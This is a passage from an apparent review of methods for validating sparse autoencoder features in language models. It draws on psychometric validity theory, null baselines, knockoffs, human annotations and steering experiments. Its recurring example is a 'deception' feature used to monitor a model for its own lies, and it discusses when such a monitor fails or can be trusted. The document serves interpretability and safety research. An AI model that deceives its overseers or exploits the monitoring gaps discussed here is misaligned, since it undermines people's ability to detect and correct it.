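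It is hard for a researcher to know where to start with a list this long. The measurement theorist Michael Kane offered a more practical method in 1992, which Messick summarises. The researcher writes out the argument that leads from a score to a decision, then looks for evidence for each assumption. Kane's example was a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and he examined seven assumptions behind it. A monitoring team might argue that the feature fires when the model is about to deceive, that it rarely fires otherwise, and that a person who reads the flagged output can tell deception from a false alarm. The team would need evidence for each of these claims, and a different use of the same feature would need a different argument.

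People can leave out an assumption they haven't noticed. Messick points out that Kane's argument never examined the use of a single total score, which lets a student offset weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. A monitoring team could just as easily forget to check whether deception by the model activates the same feature as deception in web text.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this tradition. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, validity doesn't depend on correlations with other attributes, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the score. For a deception feature, a good experiment would keep the salesman's sentence the same and change only whether he knows about the accident. If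 the activation changes with his knowledge in many such pairs, deception itself probably affects the activation. If it doesn't, the feature may be responding to the topic of used cars or to the salesman's tone.

This account is easier to apply to language models than to people. A psychologist can't trace every step from a person's intelligence to their answer on a test, but a researcher with access to a model can record and change every step between the text and the activation. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet. The detection claim meets it, because deceptive texts certainly exist. However, a claim to measure the model's own intention to deceive would require the model to have such an intention, and a high correlation couldn't make up for its absence.

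*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) compares the two sides. Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the instrument, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw from the scores. The difference matters in practice. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" really responds to secrecy, and nearly every lie in the available texts also involves a secret. The predicted correlations for deception would hold, so Cronbach and Meehl's method would support the label until someone found texts that contain one without the other. By the causal definition, the feature was never a valid measure of deception.

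In another respect, the causal definition is too broad. Taken literally, it makes a bathroom scale a valid measure of body fat, because body fat exists and gaining it raises the reading. By the same logic, a feature that fires on both deception and Korean text would be a valid measure of both. A useful standard for features must therefore combine the causal test with Messick's requirement of evidence against rival interpretations.

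### When a model represents a property

Theories of test validity were not designed to settle when part of a system represents something. Philosophers of cognitive science have worked on that question, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their ideas into tests for language models. She proposes three criteria, which she regards as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition:

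- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test for information, Harding uses a probe, a classifier that learns to predict the property $Z$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$. The amount of information is

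$$I(Z;\mathbf{h}) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid \mathbf{h})$ is what remains for someone who knows the activations. The probe's expected loss $L$ can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so the information must be at least $H(Z) - L$. If half the texts are deceptive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about deception.

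To test for use, a researcher reduces this information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at the task. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read it, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain, rather than just one. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged, because the same activations carry information about other properties. In her example, a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". Removing information about whether the nouns are singular or plural may also damage information about the sentence's structure, and either loss could stop the model from choosing "waves" over "wave".

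An SAE feature is only one possible way of reading the activations. If a researcher switches off the deception feature and nothing changes, later layers may still be getting information about deception from other directions. In Dictionary B, for example, the law feature does not activate on contracts, so switching it off on those texts has no effect, even if the model uses information about law to process every contract.

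A feature may fire on the wrong input because the model has misrepresented that input. Harding describes a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. Similarly, if the deception feature fires on a sincere apology, the label may be wrong, or the model may have misclassified the apology as a lie. A researcher could test this by asking the model whether the speaker is sincere. If it answers that the speaker is lying, and changes its answer when the researcher turns the feature down, the feature probably does represent deception and got this case wrong. If the model treats the apology as sincere throughout, the label is more likely to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reasons similarly about a small network that judges whether two inputs, such as facial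 expressions, are the same. A state that normally tracks sameness can misrepresent a pair of inputs, which helps explain why the network gives a wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. A feature might count as representing deception when the model judges apologies, but that wouldn't settle whether it does so when the model negotiates. For safety work, this restriction seems more of an advantage than a drawback, because it discourages people from relying on a feature in untested situations. The paper also drops misrepresentation from the criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Even if that is right, studying a feature's errors is still a good way to test its label.

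It can also be unclear what counts as an error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online essay, notes that a language model may be predicting the next token well, and so making no mistake by that standard, even when an observer thinks it has misrepresented something. Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher specify the task. This works for judging whether a speaker is sincere, where there is a right answer, but less well for writing a story, where a false sentence may be appropriate.

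Her criteria include use, so the claim that a model represents deception requires evidence from an intervention. The use claim in the table above is still stronger, because it is about one feature and one behaviour.

### One feature for each concept

A dictionary can contain a good deception feature and still be a poor set of features overall. Zhang and Wang argue that SAE research never made its goal for the whole set explicit, so researchers kept adding scores without saying what they were for. The goal they propose is a set of units that make explanations meaningful. Tokens don't meet it. If an explanation traces a model's answer to the word "Socrates" in a syllogism, the model could be responding to the name, to its role in the logic, or just to the capital letter. Ideally, each feature would correspond to one concept and each concept to one feature. This leads to five criteria:

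- No two features stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a feature.
- No feature mixes unrelated concepts.
- No feature is dead.
- Few features are active on any one input.

The first four follow from the one-to-one match, and the last reflects how much a person can take in. Stating a goal is an improvement because it gives a reason for each score. It also leads Zhang and Wang to give more weight to the features that contribute most to the activations, and these features have particular problems.

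The right number of features depends on how finely someone divides up the concepts, and it isn't obvious whether deception is one concept or whether lies, bluffs and omissions are three. If there are fewer features than concepts, some concepts have no feature or have to share one, and if there are more, some features are dead or duplicate others. As Zhang and Wang accept, a researcher can check whether features mix concepts only against a list of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail, and nobody has a complete list for a language model.

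For the legal texts, that list determines which dictionary matches the concepts. Dictionary A matches them one to one if they are "law" and "contracts", and dictionary B does if they are "contracts" and "other legal texts". Each dictionary meets all five criteria on its own list, so the criteria can't show which one matches the model. Reconstruction fidelity, the usual measure of whether every concept has a feature and the one Zhang and Wang use, can't show this either, because both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly.

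Zhang and Wang describe the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what the later layers do with a feature. However, the claim that the criteria are necessary holds only for a dictionary as a whole. Two duplicate deception features would break the rule against redundancy, but each could still track deception accurately and affect the model's behavior.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

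Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their standard from econometrics, where researchers who make causal claims usually state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data would determine the causal effect. For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four: the dictionary recovers the directions the model uses, its features can't be broken into simpler ones, each feature stands for one concept, and the dictionary captures everything causally relevant. A successful steering experiment, in which amplifying a feature changes the model's behaviour, shows that the direction has an effect, but many other directions might have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't establish any of the four assumptions.

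Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers they had picked by hand. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or monosemanticity as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions, and three more did so in part.

They then had two people code 30 papers. Again, none had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have seen one. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for an assumption. The smaller audit is better evidence that the problem exists, but its sample was hand-picked, so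 it can't show how common the problem is.

The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, since a causal claim needs its assumptions however many papers omit them. Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or at least stress-test them, and explain what would change if they failed. Suppose a team reports that amplifying its deception feature makes a model lie more often. It would state its assumption that the change affects lying through deception and not through general disruption. To test this, it could amplify random features by the same amount. If the model lied just as often, the team could conclude only that disturbing this layer makes the model less truthful.

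### Useful features that are not the model's concepts

Some researchers would reply that a feature can be useful without being the model's own concept. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar position in factor analysis. Psychologists who call their factors "real dimensions" of personality take on a substantial burden of proof. They can instead treat the factors as a convenient frame of reference and prefer the ones that support the most inferences most directly. Paulo and Belrose's pragmatic view of SAEs is close to this, and Lin and Liu allow for it by exempting papers that make no causal claims.

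For some purposes the reply is right. A person who wants to find deceptive emails in an archive needs a feature that detects them, whether or not the model uses that feature. Such a feature could become more trustworthy than the human judgements that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A deception feature might likewise detect lies that annotators had missed, although other evidence would have to confirm that they were lies.

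Known correlations are less useful when people apply a feature in new situations. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a psychologist can use a test score to predict sweaty palms after a failed exam if the two are known to correlate, without knowing what the test measures. But a counsellor who has to predict behaviour in situations nobody has studied needs a construct such as anxiety. A team monitoring a model for its own lies faces the same problem, because the correlations it knows come mostly from text that other people wrote, and further training may change them. The team needs to know whether the feature responds to deception or to something that usually accompanied deception in those texts. Without knowing this, it can still use the feature to find outputs worth reading, but it shouldn't treat an inactive feature as a sign that the model is being honest.

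## Comparison with dictionaries that have learned little or nothing

Suppose a team finds a feature labeled "deception" with an autointerpretation score of 0.88. To know what this is worth, the team needs to know what a meaningless feature would score. Researchers can find out with a null baseline, a dictionary or model that they have deliberately made uninformative and put through the same test. Bayes' rule shows how the comparison affects the claim:

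$$\frac{P(\text{meaningful}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{meaningless}\mid\text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{meaningful})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{meaningless})} \times \frac{P(\text{meaningful})}{P(\text{meaningless})}$$

If meaningful and meaningless dictionaries are equally likely to get the score, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds that the dictionary is meaningful. Similarly, if students who guess are as likely to pass an exam as students who know the subject, a pass is no evidence of knowledge, though some who passed may still know the subject.

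*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. A researcher builds many null models that keep the network's architecture but destroy the computation under study, for instance by randomising the weights. The researcher then compares the score from the real network with the scores from the null models.

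A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a concept's values across positions gave a useless null because it destroyed the smooth variation of real concepts, so every concept passed by more than five standard deviations. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of these networks' scores.

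### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic test found high explained variance with few true features recovered, also ran null baselines on real activations. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions that used the same data and settings:

- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns when features fire.
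- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder trains freely, but each feature's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows averages over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features. Each cell lists the BatchTopK value first, then the JumpReLU value. The causal editing value is the combined RAVEL score.

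| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.62 |

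Korznikov and colleagues summarise their baselines as matching fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline matched them on all three. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse on editing. The editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse on probing, especially with five features. The soft-frozen decoder was also the only baseline close to full training on reconstruction, and its BatchTopK version had an average autointerpretation score of 0.88.

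The dictionary with a frozen decoder is also a weak null baseline for probing and autointerpretation. Its encoder was free to learn, and Chanin's shuffling test showed that neither score depends much on the decoder. A dictionary with a frozen encoder is a fairer baseline for these two metrics, and the fully trained dictionaries beat it more clearly. On single-feature probing, they did significantly better in five of six comparisons across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer. On autointerpretation, about 30% of the frozen-encoder BatchTopK dictionary's features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained features averaged 0.90.

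The frozen decoder is the relevant null for editing, because an edit adds the features' directions back into the model. It scored 0.55, but half of the RAVEL score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so a dictionary whose edits did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen dictionary for Llama had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, yet still scored 0.485 on editing. The frozen decoder in the table gained only about a quarter as much over 0.5 as the fully trained dictionary did. On Llama and the later Gemma layer, even fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51–0.53, so near-ties there provide little evidence about the features.

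The soft-frozen decoder's tie on editing is more informative, because both scores are well above 0.5. The difference is still imprecise, since with three seeds and standard deviations of 0.04–0.05, its 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.1 either side of the estimate.

These corrections weaken the main claim, but random encoders still reached 0.64 on a probing test where chance is 0.5, so a score of 0.64 for a new dictionary is no evidence that its training helped. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that designers train all three baselines alongside any new SAE and look at the gap on each metric separately. They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves.

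### Whether a soft-frozen dictionary is random

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can hardly learn concepts because each direction can move only within a small region around its starting point. They calculate that the chance that any of 73,728 such regions contains a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$.

This calculation is about reaching the concept's direction exactly, but a feature can be useful without doing so. At the limit of 0.8, a feature's direction is

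$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any perpendicular direction of length one that training chooses. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction for deception, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Among 73,728 random starts, the closest to a given concept would have a similarity of about 0.09 and could reach about 0.67. That is just short of the 0.7 at which most studies of repeated training count two features as the same.

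Results under tighter limits also suggest that small movements matter. With a limit of 0.95, which lets each direction move by at most about 18 degrees, the BatchTopK dictionary explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. With its directions frozen at the same kind of random start, it explained 43% and scored 0.56. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fell as they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95. But the gain from allowing a little movement is at least as striking, and it could mean that training needs only a small adjustment to encode something useful.

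The best reason given for using this baseline is that ordinary training passes through a similar stage. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. The directions may move much further later in training. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), freely trained directions ended with a median similarity of only 0.23 to their starting points. In the same study, switching off a trained dictionary's features affected the model 2.1 times as much as switching off an untrained dictionary's, but only 1.2 times as much as switching off a soft-frozen dictionary's. That smaller advantage depended on how tightly the decoder was frozen.

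A soft-frozen dictionary is therefore better described as partly trained than as random. Its results show that an SAE can score well on several metrics without moving its directions far from where they started, but not that random directions would do as well.

A fully random dictionary can still be a useful check on a particular finding. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained SAE to detect whether a model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The signal was 15.9 standard deviations from the null with the trained SAE and 16.4 with a random dictionary. Fine-tuning had left a real trace, but detecting it was no evidence for the SAE's features, so the paper does not call it an "SAE signature". The study tested only one random dictionary, and another might give a weaker signal.

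### Dictionaries trained on random language models

In another kind of null, the SAE is trained as usual, but on a randomised language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained initial state and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In a further control, they kept the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

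For each SAE, a language model labeled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores for the two versions were also often similar. Autointerpretation scores differed more in smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

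Random models can do well because their input already has structure. Suppose token embeddings are sparse sums of directions plus a little noise, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

which is a sparse sum with the same activations $\mathbf{z}$ and new directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may preserve this structure or even make it sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

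An SAE can recover individual tokens even deep inside a random model. In layer 20 of one such model, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labeller wrongly described this simple pattern as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

To measure how far features go beyond single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation:

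$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest excerpts. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random models. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and high label scores, which suggests that they respond to a consistent pattern across many different words.

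Several researchers replied that the problem lay in the evaluation. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label and that the examples from random models were all of this kind. That commenter had found features in a trained model that track a token's position, and didn't expect to see them in a random one. Another would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say explicitly that their results don't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. Their paper was earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current title emphasizes the metrics.

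The replies explain the result well, but they don't show that the score is a valid measure of what a dictionary has learned. If a feature for "Stark" can score as well as a feature for deception, a high average may only mean that the dictionary has many features for individual tokens. It would help to report scores separately for features that fire on more than a few tokens.

### Outside criteria in medical images and molecules

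Autointerpretation tests a feature against a label derived from its own activations. A test against independent facts about the input may better distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tried this with 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on the outputs of two trained image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and of an untrained copy of BiomedParse. They then tested how well a classifier could recognise anatomy from the features. The results cover 32 SAE configurations per model.

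| Image model | Variance explained by SAE | Accuracy on anatomy (AUROC) | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | best about 0.82 | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | best about 0.85 | 0.356–0.714 |
| Untrained BiomedParse | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |

Some SAEs for the untrained model had higher reconstruction fidelity than any for DINOv3, yet their features were far less useful for recognising anatomy. This is strong evidence that reconstruction fidelity can't be used to measure how meaningful features are. The tasks involved normal anatomy, though, so the result doesn't show how well the features would support a diagnosis.

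The comparison also tests the image models more than the dictionaries. Anatomy is probably hard to read from an untrained model's output, and no SAE could restore information the model had lost. To test the SAE itself, Wesp and colleagues would also need a random dictionary on the trained models' outputs, like the frozen baselines for Gemma.

Their monosemanticity score is closer to a test of individual features. It takes the ten images that activate a feature most strongly and multiplies the similarity of their sets of visible organs by the concentration of the organ counts on a few organs. Wesp and colleagues say that the random baseline scores well below both trained models. The gap is clear for DINOv3, but the ranges for BiomedParse and its untrained copy overlap. They also left the untrained model out of their test of automatically written labels. Given Heap and colleagues' results,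 that comparison would have been more interesting, because it would have shown whether labels can look convincing for random image features too.

An outside criterion doesn't always separate trained from untrained networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested a network that designs molecules, using classifiers that predict chemical properties from its internal activity. An untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network on every property, and on drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had learned something that these tests couldn't detect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, offers a general explanation that random networks already make many properties of their input easy for a linear classifier to read. A criterion therefore has to depend on something the network could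 only have learned, and testing an untrained copy is a good way to check whether it does.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Comparison with null dictionaries tests a whole dictionary or its average score, but a researcher often wants to know which of thousands of features are related to a concept. Many will seem related by chance. If none of 32,768 features had anything to do with sentiment, testing each at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,640 of them as related to it.

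*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature its own null. The researcher generates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no information about the concept beyond what the real features provide.

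A classifier then predicts the concept from the features and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest observed size of score $t$ for which

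$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1, \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate on average.

Enkhbayar applied this method to sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a Pythia-70M dictionary. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 features with scores of at least 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. If the assumptions hold, about 13 false discoveries would be typical among 129 selections, but the guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, not this particular list.

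Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no signal relevant to sentiment. The method can't show this, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so if two features both track praise, it may select only one or neither. Enkhbayar describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, but pure noise is expected to produce some negative scores under this method.

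The guarantee also depends on realistic knockoffs, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a normal distribution. SAE activations don't follow one, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring features fired on only 5% of inputs. The classifier might score real features above knockoffs partly because of this difference, and the true false discovery rate could then exceed 10%. A test on synthetic data with known answers would show how serious the problem is. The study reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on its training data.

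Even with perfect knockoffs, selection would show only that a feature helps predict sentiment, not that its concept is sentiment. A feature for the word "dull" could pass, and so could some features from a frozen encoder, since random combinations of a trained model's activations can carry information about sentiment. Testing only the most active features also limits the method's use for safety work, because a feature for a rare behaviour such as deception would probably never be tested.

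## Whether different measures of a concept agree with the feature

A feature that beats its null baselines has picked up something real, but this may not be the concept in its label. Checking the label requires convergent evidence, meaning agreement with other measures of the same concept. Campbell and Fiske argued that such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common, so the other measure should not share the feature's training or its labeller. Autointerpretation scores don't meet this condition, because the feature's own activations determine both the label and the excerpts used to test it.

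A team that wanted to check its deception feature would have three main options:

| Comparison | What it still shares with the feature | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations of new texts | Only the texts | Detection |
| A classifier or dictionary trained on annotations | The model's activations | Detection, and that this layer carries the information |
| Effects of ablating (switching off) or amplifying the feature | The feature's own direction | Use |

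### Human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. People had already annotated the images, marking attributes such as a striped belly on birds and objects such as umbrellas in everyday scenes.

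For each attribute, they looked for the feature that was active on the most similar set of images, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature. If 40 images activate a feature, 30 of them show striped bellies, and the collection has 60 images with striped bellies, then $P$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.6.

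Klotz and colleagues also matched attributes to groups of up to three features, counting an attribute as present if any feature in the group fired. This would help with dictionary B from the legal-text example. Its law feature misses every contract, so it has an F1 of 0.67 for legal text, but together with the contract feature it reaches 1. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an accidental match, so they subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

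A second test used pairs of images that differed in one attribute. An image generator edited a photograph, for instance to turn a solid belly into a striped one, and the researchers checked whether the matched features responded:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the features for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same quantity for the removed attribute. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs, the "solid" features switch off in 50%, and nothing changes in the wrong direction, the score $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$ out of a maximum of 2.

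This experiment comes close to testing validity as Borsboom and colleagues define it, because it changes the attribute and observes the measure. It changes the image and leaves the vision model's processing alone, so it is strong evidence that the feature detects the attribute but no evidence that the model uses the feature. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as causal alignment.

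Trained dictionaries scored clearly higher than an untrained one on both tests, and the untrained one scored close to zero on edited images. Three existing metrics didn't reliably distinguish trained dictionaries from the untrained one. However, every dictionary scored well below classifiers trained directly on the annotations, so small groups of features recovered only part of the information in the vision models.

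The two tests also disagreed sometimes. For TopK dictionaries on bird images, the match with annotations improved up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, dictionaries whose feature groups matched the annotations better were no more likely to respond correctly to edits. This is probably because attributes occur together. A feature for one species of striped bird would match the "striped" annotation fairly well, but it might not react when only the belly changes. A team working with text could have the same problem if it checked a deception feature only against annotated documents, not edited pairs.

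### Supervised dictionaries

Researchers can also use annotations to build a reference dictionary for comparison. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) introduced this approach with a simple task for GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

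For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction from averages. For prompts in which Mary is the name that appears once, it is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector. Adding $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Alex}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ to an activation should then make the model behave as if the prompt had named Alex. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation from a prompt about Alex.

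Each edit with an SAE removed one feature and added another. The experiment also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because edits could succeed even if no feature represented a single name. This would happen if the dictionary had a separate feature for every combination of the three attributes, since any edit would then work with a single swap.

SAEs with the original ReLU design did much worse than the supervised dictionary, while gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it. (A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.) An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so the result depended on the learned directions. The SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionary when the researchers could swap whichever active features worked best. They did less well when the researchers had to use the features that best detected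 each name, which suggests that the feature that best detects a name is not always the best one for changing it.

This is good evidence that SAEs can recover attributes a model uses, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained only on prompts from this task, and the TopK version had three active features to match the three attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the attributes themselves, so an SAE that found a different but equally useful set could score badly.

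### Ablating and amplifying features

If a label describes what a feature does in the model, amplifying the feature should bring the labeled concept into the model's output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering a model this way. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured each SAE's interpretability by its average autointerpretation score. To measure steering, they amplified features while the model followed instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

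They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The overall correlation between label and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest dictionaries and indistinguishable from zero among the least sparse. Among dictionaries of equal sparsity, it averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore exist only because sparsity affects both scores.

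Most features hardly steered the model, with average scores of 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2 before any selection. Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores roughly doubled, and their correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best.

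The study's data don't support this conclusion, because the interpretability score was still the average for the whole dictionary, and the selected features could have had much better or worse labels than the rest. The original correlation also compares dictionaries, so it can't show whether a well-labeled feature steers better than a poorly labeled one in the same dictionary. The study does show that a dictionary's average label score is a weak guide to how well its features steer.

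A direction can also match a concept almost perfectly while the feature never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this with a small synthetic model that represented 22 true features in eight dimensions. Bal trained one good and one deliberately poor TopK SAE, paired each true feature with the most similar learned direction, and presented each true feature alone. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 paired features (77%) never fired, compared with 2 (9%) in the good one. Ablating the features that never fired had no effect.

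The 77% figure needs a correction. The abstract says these features met the usual threshold of 0.90 cosine similarity, but on average only 11% of the true features met it in dictionaries trained with the poor dictionary's settings. Most of the 17 were bad matches. When Bal retrained both dictionaries with a fully repeatable procedure, 18 of 22 features met the threshold in the poor dictionary, and 3 of those 18 (17%) never fired. In the good dictionary, 2 of 22 never fired, as before.

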